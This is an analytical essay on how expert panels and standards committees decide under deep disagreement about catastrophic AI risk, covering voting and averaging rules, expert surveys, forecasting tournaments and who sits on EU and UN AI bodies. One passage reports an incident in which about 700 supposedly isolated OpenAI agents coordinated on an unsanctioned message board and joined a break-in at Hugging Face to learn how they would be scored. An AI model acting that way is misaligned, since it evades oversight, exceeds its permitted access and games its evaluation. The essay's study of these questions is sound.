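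An American programme of the late 1990s took roughly the last of these routes. The US Environmental Protection Agency brought together companies from six industries, government officials and campaign groups to agree on better environmental policy. *Building Sector-Based Consensus* (Coglianese and Allen, 2003) reports that the participants ran into delays and tended to turn to projects they could agree on, such as training manuals and case studies. It attributes the programme's modest results partly to the consensus requirement. This was a single programme, though, and ambitious reforms might have stalled under majority voting too.

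Harter thought competing interests could not negotiate a dispute over fundamental values. His warning may apply less to AI risk, where Koçak and colleagues found that people disagree mostly about causes and forecasts. But a forecast that nobody can check in time may be just as hard to negotiate.

Coglianese's argument is strongest where the alternative to consensus is an accountable agency that can hear everyone and then decide. No such global agency exists for AI, so the alternative to a weak international standard may be no international standard. A weak rule can also be the correct one. If the chance of harm really is 0.1%, the committee was right to reject the expensive safeguard.

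### Averaging the probabilities

A group could avoid the veto by combining its members' estimates into a single number. The arithmetic mean of 10% and 0.1% is 5.05%, which gives an expected benefit of about 2.5, so the committee should buy the safeguard. The geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 1%, which gives an expected benefit of 0.5, so the committee should refuse. The results differ because the arithmetic mean depends almost entirely on the higher estimate, while the geometric mean is a factor of ten from each.

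The choice of method matters as much as the choice of voting rule. The table shows how many of the twenty members must hold the 10% view for the committee to adopt the 1-unit safeguard, if the rest hold the 0.1% view and everyone votes accordingly.

| How the committee decides | Worried members needed |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of the estimates | 4 |
| Simple majority | 11 |
| Geometric mean of the estimates | 14 |
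| ISO enquiry ballot | 15 |
| Unanimity | 20 |

The ISO figure treats each member as a country that casts a valid vote, with no votes from outside the committee.

Both the arithmetic mean of the probabilities and the geometric mean of the odds have respectable arguments in their favor. Suppose a test produces a result that is ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. If each member updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, and the group then takes the arithmetic mean, it gets 26.8%. If the group instead updates its original average of 5.05%, it gets 34.7%. The order of averaging and updating shouldn't matter, and it doesn't if the group takes the geometric mean of the odds, as statisticians often do. That method gives 1.04% before the test and 9.5% afterwards in either order.

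If a group of twenty combines its estimates with a geometric mean, one member who puts the chance of catastrophe at zero brings the group's figure down to zero, whatever the other nineteen think. An arithmetic mean gives similar power to a member who is certain of catastrophe. If nineteen members say 0.1% and one says 100%, the average is about 5.1%, and the group buys the safeguard.

Members who know the method can exploit it. If the committee were evenly split, the worried half could get its way under the geometric mean by claiming any figure above 40%, unless the sceptics lowered theirs in response. Under the arithmetic mean, lowering their figure would not help the sceptics, because the average would still be 5% if all ten claimed zero.

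### Why sensible people might not converge

Averaging would be unnecessary if the members came to agree. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that two rational people's estimates must be equal if they start from the same prior probabilities and each knows the other's current estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. They don't need to share their evidence. A sceptic who heard that a colleague with the same starting point estimated 10% would infer that the colleague had seen something alarming, and the colleague would learn from the sceptic's low figure in the same way.

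Experts who have heard each other out and still say 10% and 0.1% must therefore be violating at least one of Aumann's conditions, most likely the shared prior. Someone who thinks of AI as one more useful technology will start with a very different prior from someone who thinks of it as a potential rival to humans, and the theorem provides no way to choose between the two priors.

Committee members may also be estimating different things, since someone could reasonably give different probabilities for the two 2026 definitions of loss of control. They may not be sincere, either. Buchanan and Tullock expect people who are bargaining to hide their true preferences, and a delegate may be defending the position of an employer or a government.

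Persistent disagreement doesn't prove that anyone is foolish or dishonest, and it can continue despite a good deal of new evidence. A test result ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't would raise the worried members' estimate from 10% to 53%, but the sceptics' only from 0.1% to 1%. The sceptics would still vote against the safeguard. It would take a result about twenty times as likely to bring them to 2%, where they would be indifferent between voting for the safeguard and against it.

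### Whether panels should aim for consensus

A scientific panel doesn't have to choose a safeguard, so it could simply report who believes what. Bommasani argues that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, should go further and organise consensus on AI policy. The proposal follows the IPCC in preferring reasoned discussion to voting, and in reporting uncertainty and rival interpretations when researchers disagree. But Bommasani warns that parallel attempts to form a consensus could fragment the collective view.

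The philosophers John Beatty and Alfred Moore doubt that unanimity makes a panel more trustworthy. In *Should We Aim for Consensus?* (2010), they argue that a panel's authority comes from the quality of its deliberation, and that a persistent minority whose arguments nobody can dismiss improves that quality. Requiring unanimity gives members a reason to hide their disagreements. Beatty and Moore instead propose "deliberative acceptance", in which members let a conclusion stand as the group's because they consider the discussion adequate, and the report states how much disagreement remains. The UN panel's "broad consensus" only partly meets this standard, since it doesn't reveal how many members had doubts.

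Miriam Solomon, another philosopher, questions whether discussion helps at all. She argues in *Groupthink versus the Wisdom of Crowds* (2006) that pressure to agree can lead a group to suppress relevant data, and that combining individual judgements can produce better decisions than talking until everyone agrees. She values dissent because dissenters often hold data or insights that the group would otherwise lose. If Solomon is right, the fragmentation that worries Bommasani could be useful, since two panels that reach the same finding separately give stronger evidence than one large panel. However, the two main international panels on AI are not fully separate, because Bengio helps lead both. Combining individual judgements also requires choosing a method, and different methods can turn the same estimates into 5.05% or 1%.

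In *When Is Consensus Knowledge Based?* (2013), Boaz Miller considers when outsiders should trust agreement among experts. Experts may agree because they share a bias or a common enemy, so Miller would trust their agreement only when knowledge is the best explanation for it. That is more likely when the experts use the same terms and standards of evidence, when several kinds of evidence seem to support the conclusion, and when its supporters come from varied backgrounds. Experts on catastrophic AI risk are far from sharing terms and standards. They could do better on variety, and a finding that both LeCun and Yampolskiy endorsed would deserve more attention than one endorsed only by Yampolskiy's allies.

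A vote in a standards committee is much weaker evidence, because its result depends on the measure's cost as well as the members' beliefs. If all twenty members sincerely vote for the measure that costs 0.04, an outsider can infer only that each of them puts the chance of harm at 0.08% or more. If the committee rejects the 1-unit safeguard under a unanimity rule, the outsider can infer only that at least one member puts the chance below 2%. A journalist would therefore be wrong to report the first vote as expert alarm or the second as expert reassurance.

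### Agreeing on the action but not the reason

The committee passes the cheap measure without settling its dispute. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this sort of result an incompletely theorised agreement. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), he points out that people may want to protect endangered species because they think humans have duties to nature, because ecosystems depend on those species, or because an obscure plant might yield a medicine. Sunstein was writing mainly about judges, who often agree on the outcome of a case and a modest reason for it while disagreeing about deeper theory. This lets them decide cases without rejecting the losing side's most basic beliefs.

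Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). They were concerned about a split between researchers focused on near-term problems and those focused on long-term ones, and argued that the two camps could cooperate on selected policies for their own reasons. One of their examples is protecting public debate and people's ability to make informed decisions. Since the break-in at Hugging Face, basic cybersecurity seems like another policy both camps could support. People who fear loss of control want AI agents contained, and even those who find that fear far-fetched want to keep intruders out.

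Members who disagree about the danger can still agree on a safeguard that has other benefits, but only if it costs little. Suppose a safeguard that costs 1 unit also prevents ordinary security incidents, a benefit everyone values at 0.96. The sceptics now expect a total benefit of 1.01 and vote yes. If the same safeguard cost 4 units, the worried members would still want it, because they expect a benefit of 5.96, but the sceptics would vote no. To win their votes, the worried members would have to convince them that the danger is real, an argument everyone could avoid when the safeguard cost 1 unit.

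If-then commitments only postpone this problem. A developer gives up little by signing one until a model fails the test. The developer may then have to delay a release, and if it never believed in the danger, it will have a strong incentive to dispute the result. A committee that can't agree on an expensive clause can leave it out, whereas Sunstein's judges have to decide the case in front of them, by majority vote if necessary.

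## How far experts disagree, and whether discussion brings them closer

Real experts disagree as widely as the hypothetical committee in which half the members put the chance of harm at 10% and the other half at 0.1%. Some researchers have measured this disagreement with surveys. Others have brought together people who disagree, let them argue, and then asked for their estimates again.

### The 2023 survey

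The most frequently quoted figure comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, for which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, all of whom had recently published at leading AI venues. They asked 1,321 of them how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the question, gives the median answer as 5% and the mean as 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high figures.

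Other respondents saw slightly different versions of the question, such as one limited to the next hundred years, and the medians were all 5% or 10%. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Even among the 68% who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, almost half gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 5% or more.

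Small changes in wording had a large effect on some other answers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but it did not reach 50% until 2116 for machines being able to take over every occupation, which is nearly the same milestone. An extinction estimate of 5% is therefore best read as "unlikely, but not negligible".

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, cites the 38% figure as support for a "broad consensus" that catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) is a significant threat. But 38% is the share of researchers who put the chance at 10% or more, so 62% put it lower. The survey supports the weaker claim that most respondents did not dismiss the danger. It remains the usual benchmark for expert opinion,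 and *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) used it to represent human experts when comparing them with 241 language models.

### Who answers

Only about 15% of the roughly 20,000 researchers contacted took part. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, argues in its *FAQ* that worried researchers did not drive the result. The invitation didn't mention risk, most respondents were paid, and about 95% of those who answered one question reached the end. People who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median answer of 5%. This last check is persuasive, but we still can't tell from it what the other 85% think.

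Self-selection can be much stronger. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience answered nearly the same question as the 2023 survey, and the median was in the 40–60% range. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference partly to who chose to come, and partly to changes in the wording and two years of progress in AI. Standards committees select their members more like the event than the survey, because people volunteer or their employers send them, so their average opinion may differ greatly from the field's.

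### Tools or agents

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked why experts' estimates differ. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 took part. About two-thirds were academics, and only around ten were AI safety researchers, most of whom were recruited through an AI safety fellowship.

Respondents' answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a misbehaving system, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. The other group saw advanced AI as an agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. Because the groups disagree about what AI is, a test result that alarms the second may look like an ordinary software fault to the first.

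Field found that 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both. A chair who asked a committee whether catastrophic risk deserves attention could get a large majority saying yes even if members disagreed about how serious the risk is.

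Respondents who knew the vocabulary of AI safety tended to worry more, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. 63% of respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. But the evidence that unfamiliarity leads to scepticism is thin. The correlation between knowing that term and disagreeing that the risks are overstated was 0.23, so familiarity with it accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. People who are already worried also have more reason to learn the term.

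He also gave each respondent one of four short texts. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention extinction. The readers became slightly more worried, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. But less than five minutes of reading is a weak test of whether arguments work, and sceptics had no chance to reply.

### A panel that answers repeatedly

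A single survey can't show whether anyone has changed their mind. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, therefore started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to question the same people repeatedly. The panel includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry, along with superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that repeated questioning may help separate real changes of opinion from noise. The panellists take the work seriously; *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

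The panel's newest estimates of catastrophe come from May and June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as anything that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. If AI progresses slowly, the median expert puts the chance of AI causing such a catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, the figures are 1% and 10%. The panellists disagreed about whether a disaster would grow that large, because some expected earlier accidents to prompt protective rules.

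The experts and superforecasters were much less divided about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. This could help a committee, because members who reject talk of extinction may still accept a clause about failures in critical infrastructure.

Some of the panel's percentages are predictions of what the panel itself will later say, rather than probabilities of events. The Institute initially reported one such answer as an ordinary probability. After criticism in a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, it corrected the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the "rapid" scenario as the best description of AI in 2030. That could be true even if every expert was certain that progress would not be rapid but expected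 a minority to say otherwise.

### The 2022 tournament

Unlike these surveys, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked people to persuade each other. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts estimate the chances of several kinds of disaster. They made their forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and read other teams' arguments. The Institute rewarded accuracy and explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

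The AI experts and superforecasters still finished far apart. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Individual estimates differed much more. Seven participants said zero, and even without them, the middle 90% of answers ran from about one in a million to 37%. The two groups' estimates hardly moved towards each other.

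The near-term forecasts of superforecasters and experts don't show which group to trust more. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, and finds that the two groups did about equally well overall. Both underestimated progress in AI. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened that July.

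The experts were closer on that question, but their view of extinction could still be wrong, since someone can predict the technology well and misjudge its effects on people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* leaves open whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on existential risk. More of the tournament's questions will have answers by 2030.

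### Eight weeks of argument

Perhaps the tournament covered too many subjects for anyone to argue properly about AI. In 2023 the Institute tried an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI, all experts on the subject, and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. For eight weeks they read background material, discussed it, and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds.

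The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 25% at the start and 20% at the end. The sceptics' median rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. In the committee example, where anyone whose estimate is above 2% should want the safeguard, these shifts would not have changed a typical member's vote.

The best crux the participants found that anyone could settle by 2030 was whether an independent evaluator would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the twenty-percentage-point gap between them by only about one point. Most of their disagreement concerned what would happen much later, and how readily the world changes. The sceptics thought that extinction required many unlikely steps and that change usually comes slowly. The worried participants thought the arrival of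 highly capable AI would be more like the arrival of a new species.

The sceptics and the worried group did agree on some important matters. Both put the chance of very powerful AI by 2100 at about 90%. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would have severe effects within the next thousand years, such as extinction, a large fall in population or very low wellbeing. So although the sceptics doubted that AI would destroy humanity this century, they were not complacent about AI in general.

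This study is better evidence than a survey would be that discussion alone does not close the gap, because the participants had time, payment and well-informed opponents. But it included only 22 people, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how a more typical group would behave. People with moderate views might be easier to persuade.

### The Delphi study

In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's ratings and reasons, and then revise their answers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025, reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Of the 272 experts who took part, 214 completed all three rounds. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic.

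On average, the panel gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if nobody took additional precautions. Dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design, received the highest estimate, 21.5%, and AI that pursues goals that conflict with human goals received about 17%. With "pragmatic" precautions, these two estimates fell to 12% and 9%, and five risks remained above 10%.

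These figures are much higher than the LEAP panel's, partly because Saeri and colleagues defined "catastrophic" differently. Their definition included more than a million deaths, but also financial losses above $100 billion, a global loss of privacy or the worldwide collapse of democracy. They raised the financial threshold from $10 billion because some risks already caused more damage than that each year. According to MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, experts had to choose the highest level that applied if several kinds of harm were possible. An expensive cyberattack could therefore count as catastrophic without killing anyone. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) leaves this out when it presents the result as a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or of harm that could kill millions of people.

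| Study | Respondents | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 survey | AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 5% |
| 2022 tournament | AI experts | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| 2022 tournament | Superforecasters | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Adversarial collaboration, final | Worried experts | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% |
| Adversarial collaboration, final | Sceptics | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% |
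| LEAP, 2026 | Experts | Death of over 10% of people by 2030, rapid progress | 1% |
| Delphi study | AI risk specialists | Over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar by 2030, from dangerous capabilities | 21.5% |

The Delphi figure is a mean and the others are medians, so it would also look higher if a few people gave very large numbers.

Different definitions can't explain the whole gap between the LEAP and Delphi estimates. LEAP's smaller disaster has the same $100 billion threshold and requires only 50 deaths. The median expert gave it a 62% chance of happening by 2050 and, if it happened at all, a 25% chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 16% chance of any such event by 2031, less than the Delphi panel gave to dangerous capabilities alone. The Delphi panel could also count harms to democracy and privacy, which may explain some of the gap, but recruitment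 probably played a part too.

Saeri and colleagues found panellists through a database of experts, referrals from other participants, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. Of the 826 invitations they could track, 20% led to a completed survey. Panellists needed at least two years' relevant experience or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. They rated the severity of only the risks they considered themselves expert in. As a result, between 34 and 163 people rated each risk, and they may have been the people most worried about it. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

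The study did not test for consensus on the severity of the 18 risks, though readers could easily mistake the list for a consensus finding. It did test for consensus on who was vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for it, and there the experts often agreed. Consensus required at least 90% of ratings to be within one point of the median and more than 60% to be exactly on it, although a supplement gives the second figure as 50%. The experts differed most on severity, especially on the probability of catastrophe. An average can hide such disagreement. If one expert gave catastrophe a 40% probability and three others gave it zero, the average would be 10%.

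The published results mainly report the panel's final averages, so they don't show how far anyone moved between rounds. The written comments do show where the panellists disagreed. On AI pursuing its own goals, some pointed to systems that had already deceived people and expected much more capable ones by 2030. Others replied that AI has no real goals and that any harm would come from values humans had put into it. Saeri and colleagues say the Delphi method "exposes rather than resolves" these disagreements, and they suggest adversarial collaboration as a next step. The 2023 attempt at such a collaboration suggests that the benefits may be limited.

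### The same dispute in public

The dispute over whether AI has goals also recurs in the podcast debates. In an analysis first released in December 2025, Koçak and colleagues grouped each side's arguments by the mechanism they relied on. Pessimists most often described a superintelligence pursuing aims that had no place for people, while optimists mostly relied on gradual progress and deliberate design. In effect, the two sides disagree about whether engineers can anticipate what they build or whether important behaviour emerges that nobody planned.

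Optimists and pessimists contradict each other more often about existential risk than about other effects of AI. Koçak and colleagues paired optimistic and pessimistic conclusions and found that the two were incompatible in 82% of pairs on existential risk, 37% on employment and 26% on human relationships. Many people who seem to disagree about employment or relationships could therefore both be right. Careful wording can often accommodate both sides on jobs, but a drafter has much less room to do this on extinction.

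Speakers left many premises unstated, especially those about values, so language models had to infer them. Koçak and colleagues may therefore have missed some moral disagreement. But they point out that participants in the adversarial collaboration had far more time to raise such disagreement, and little emerged there either. They warn that disputes over forecasts and causes could still become conflicts of identity, which would be harder to settle with evidence.

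### Whether 2026 narrowed the gap

Experts and superforecasters seem to have moved closer on how much AI will matter. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, panellists rated AI's expected impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups shrank by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17. Even so, 74% of individuals stayed within one point of their earlier answer.

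AI then advanced faster than many of the experts expected. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert forecast was a 60% chance that AI would help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040. OpenAI's agents solved one in September 2026, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

That autumn, some forecasters shortened their timelines sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), all the authors from the AI Futures Project, known for its scenario "AI 2027", said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed its development. Previously, even the author with the shortest timeline had given only a 50% chance of its arriving before 2029. They based their new forecasts mainly on an estimate that AI was already speeding up research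 at one company.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a November debate published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Ege Erdil gave only about a 20% chance that AI would rapidly improve itself beyond every human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. That spring, LEAP's experts had given a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, a somewhat different milestone, assuming it arrives this century. People who follow the technology closely can still disagree by more than a decade about when it will reach or surpass human ability.

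Agreement about when powerful AI will arrive would not settle how dangerous it is. The two sides of the adversarial collaboration already agreed that very powerful AI was likely this century, yet their estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 150. The LEAP estimates give a rough idea of how much timelines matter. The median expert put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. If someone who accepts those figures, and ignores anything in between, raises their estimate of the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 80%, their overall estimate of catastrophe rises from 3.6% to 8.4%. This more than doubles the estimate, but the gap between the worried participants and the sceptics is far larger.

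The break-in at Hugging Face gave experts something more directly relevant to argue about. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how their evaluators would score them.

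People who see AI as an agent will notice that the systems coordinated and broke through a barrier without anyone asking them to, while those who see it as a tool will notice that the systems were still trying to do well on a test and that better security might have stopped them. The incident also bears on the adversarial collaboration's main crux, since the agents gained access to resources they were not supposed to have. But it did not show that they could copy themselves and resist shutdown indefinitely, and even a clear yes to that question was expected to bring the two sides only about a point closer.

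It is too early to say how much the incident changed expert opinion. The LEAP survey on catastrophe closed in June, before the break-in, and the Delphi study ended the previous autumn. Several current and former researchers at leading AI companies have since made their fears public. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) lists Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who put it at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown.

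These estimates are alarming, but they cover different periods and rest on different assumptions, and researchers who see little danger have less reason to publicize their views. They also do not show that anyone's opinion changed. LEAP could test that by asking its panellists the June questions again.

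## Who takes part, and whose claims to legitimacy are disputed

Surveys describe opinion across a whole field, but the members of a standards committee or expert panel are not a random sample of it. Most critics of these bodies object to who takes part.

### Europe's AI standards committee

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee, JTC 21, in 2021 to write standards for AI, including those that support the AI Act. They don't publish a list of its members. The Brussels campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for its January 2025 report, *Bias baked in*, looking for people who said they belonged to JTC 21 or whom others described as involved. It added a few names from sources such as conference pages. Of the 143 people it found, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies (55% together). Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil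 society.

The sample was incomplete. The Commission told the group that JTC 21 had more than 200 experts. The group also could not confirm that everyone it found was a member. Consultants looking for clients have more reason than civil servants to list their membership online, though the group saw no reason to expect a bias in who does.

Later figures are much larger. *European standardization in flux* (Hennessy and Mügge, 2026) cites over 1,000 experts, more than on any other CEN-CENELEC technical committee. Far fewer come to the main meetings. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that about 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the committee's plenary in Copenhagen that November. Groups representing consumers, trade unions, small firms, equality bodies and children attended, but the newsletter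 doesn't say how many people each sent.

The European Commission has described the make-up of the committee, JTC 21, in two apparently contradictory ways. In January 2025 it acknowledged to Corporate Europe Observatory that industry still had a majority. In a later reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, it said a survey begun in March 2025 showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

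The difference may come from a change in membership or from how members were categorized. Industry's share of the 143 people in the Observatory's sample is 55% if consultants count as industry and 38% if they count as independents. The Commission's reply includes neither a breakdown nor a response rate, so outsiders can't tell how consultants were classified in the survey.

National committees matter more than these totals suggest, because they decide how their countries vote. Corporate Europe Observatory also examined three national committees that disclose who participates.

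| Committee | People | Industry | Academics | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 sample | 143 | 55%, including consultancies | 16%, including think tanks | 9% |
| France | Not given | Over half | 18% | 4% |
| United Kingdom | 89 | Over half | About 20% | 2% |
| Netherlands | 52 | 58% | Not given | Not given |

"Industry" includes firms with opposing interests, and a committee with a large industry majority can still leave most companies unrepresented. For *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 organisations that develop AI, including the French model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing. They identified unequal participation and influence in standards committees as one of the main problems, especially for start-ups and small firms. Two of the three authors worked for a company that tests AI systems, and the interviewees would have to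 bear the costs of compliance, so both groups had reasons to want more help for small firms. But Corporate Europe Observatory, which has no such stake, makes a similar complaint.

### The code of practice and the two panels

The drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI was easier to join. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest, and the Commission received 430 written submissions. But model providers also had dedicated workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs, which other participants did not attend.

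The Observatory concluded that providers would do most of the work and that the result would favour them. However, the independent chairs wrote the drafts, and they needed information that only the providers had. Two of the chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Nuria Oliver, defended the first draft, arguing that the providers, most of them from outside Europe, would have to follow some basic rules and reduce risks they were "uniquely placed to address".

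The Observatory's complaint is compatible with Hugging Face's suspicion that the largest developers' influence had skewed the code towards remote risks. A large developer might resist strict rules in general but still welcome a requirement for risk assessments it already carries out.

The UN's scientific panel on AI has 40 members, selected from more than 2,600 candidates. Twelve come from Europe, including Russia and Turkey, and two from the United States (Desmarais, *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm*, 2026). The American number is low partly because of a cap on members from any one country. In *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger* (2025), the environmental scientist Amaj Rahimi-Midani explains that no more than two members may share a nationality or an institution, and warns that this could exclude some of the best candidates.

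Under this rule, the United States and China can have at most four of the 40 seats between them, although they account for about three-quarters of known large-scale AI models, according to Hennessy and Mügge's 2025 figures. The panel's makeup therefore reflects who has to live with AI much better than it reflects who builds it.

The advisory panel of the *International AI Safety Report* has no comparable quota, so its regional balance depends on which governments and organisations nominated someone. Its make-up also matters less, because the panel only comments on drafts.

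### Why some groups are better represented

Experts on JTC 21 typically pay their own travel and hotel costs, and joining a national delegation usually means paying a membership fee. These sums hardly matter to a multinational. To help other groups take part, EU law recognises four organisations, which represent small firms, consumers, the environment and workers. The Commission says it gives an average of €1.65 million a year to the organisation for small firms, €1.37 million to the one for consumers, €833,000 to the one for the environment and €366,000 to the one for workers, or about €4.2 million in total. This has to cover their work on all European standards, not just those on AI.

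According to the Commission's own evaluation, the grants cover most of these organisations' costs, but long procedures and a shortage of people who understand standardisation still hold them back. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC told Corporate Europe Observatory that taking part in meetings and consolidating everyone's feedback was a full-time job. Another non-profit expert said it took nine months just to get access to the documents.

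A multinational can join the national standards body of every country where it has a branch. One anonymous expert recalled a meeting where people from seven countries made very similar points. This looked like consensus, but they all had the same line manager. Corporate Europe Observatory also found that Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. Heads of delegation must present the position agreed at home, but they usually have a lot of influence over that position.

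Such duplication makes it harder for a chair to judge which interests support or oppose a text. The online platform that JTC 21 uses shows only which national body appointed each expert, and consultants don't have to disclose their clients. A chair could therefore mistake one company's view for support from seven countries. Experienced chairs probably know who works for whom, but outsiders can't check, because the code of conduct forbids participants to reveal each other's identity or affiliation without consent when repeating what they heard.

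The duplication could also affect votes. Germany, France and Italy together have a large enough population to defeat a standard in CEN's separate count for the European Economic Area. A company active in all three national committees would still have to win over those committees' other members, who may number in the dozens. In practice, it may have fewer people to persuade. An official on one national committee said about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the standards.

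The four recognised organisations can join European committees by right and argue for changes, but they can't vote. They have no such right in ISO and IEC, where a committee's national members decide whether to admit an outside group as a non-voting liaison. Hennessy and Mügge report that some committees turned away the environmental, trade union and small-business organisations. This affects Europe too, because more than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing in late 2024 closely resembled ISO/IEC ones.

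Groups without a vote can still have considerable influence over a draft. The small-business organisation runs the JTC 21 working group on risk management, and ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) reports that the Commission has proposed replacing the regulation that gives them the right to take part, so their legal position may change.

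### Whether both sides of the risk dispute are present

All these counts sort people by employer or country, which is a poor guide to whether they fear a catastrophe. Some researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI fear extinction, while Hugging Face, also an AI company, is sceptical. Field's mostly academic respondents were divided too.

The rules for JTC 21 give people worried about present harms a more secure place than people worried about catastrophe. Small firms, consumers, workers and environmental groups all have recognised representatives. These organisations could take up catastrophic risk, but it isn't their main purpose. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on severe risks from advanced AI, had people at the Copenhagen plenary, but they came as members of national delegations. That route is less secure, but it may be more valuable because delegations can vote.

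So at least a few people who worry about catastrophe take part in JTC 21. Sceptics almost certainly do too, given how common scepticism is among researchers, but they are hard to count because they have no organisation of their own. The balance between the two groups matters less here than it did for the code, because the Commission asked JTC 21 for standards on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure. Kilian and colleagues noted in March 2025 that the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models.

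The balance of opinion matters much more on the UN panel, which has to assess the evidence on loss of control. The UN resolution requires a balance of geography and gender, but Rahimi-Midani mentions no such requirement for views on risk. The 2023 survey of AI researchers offers a rough benchmark. If the UN had drawn 40 people at random from the respondents, between 15 and 20 would have given at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The panel needn't match this, since it includes people from other fields, but an anonymous poll of its members would show how far it differs.

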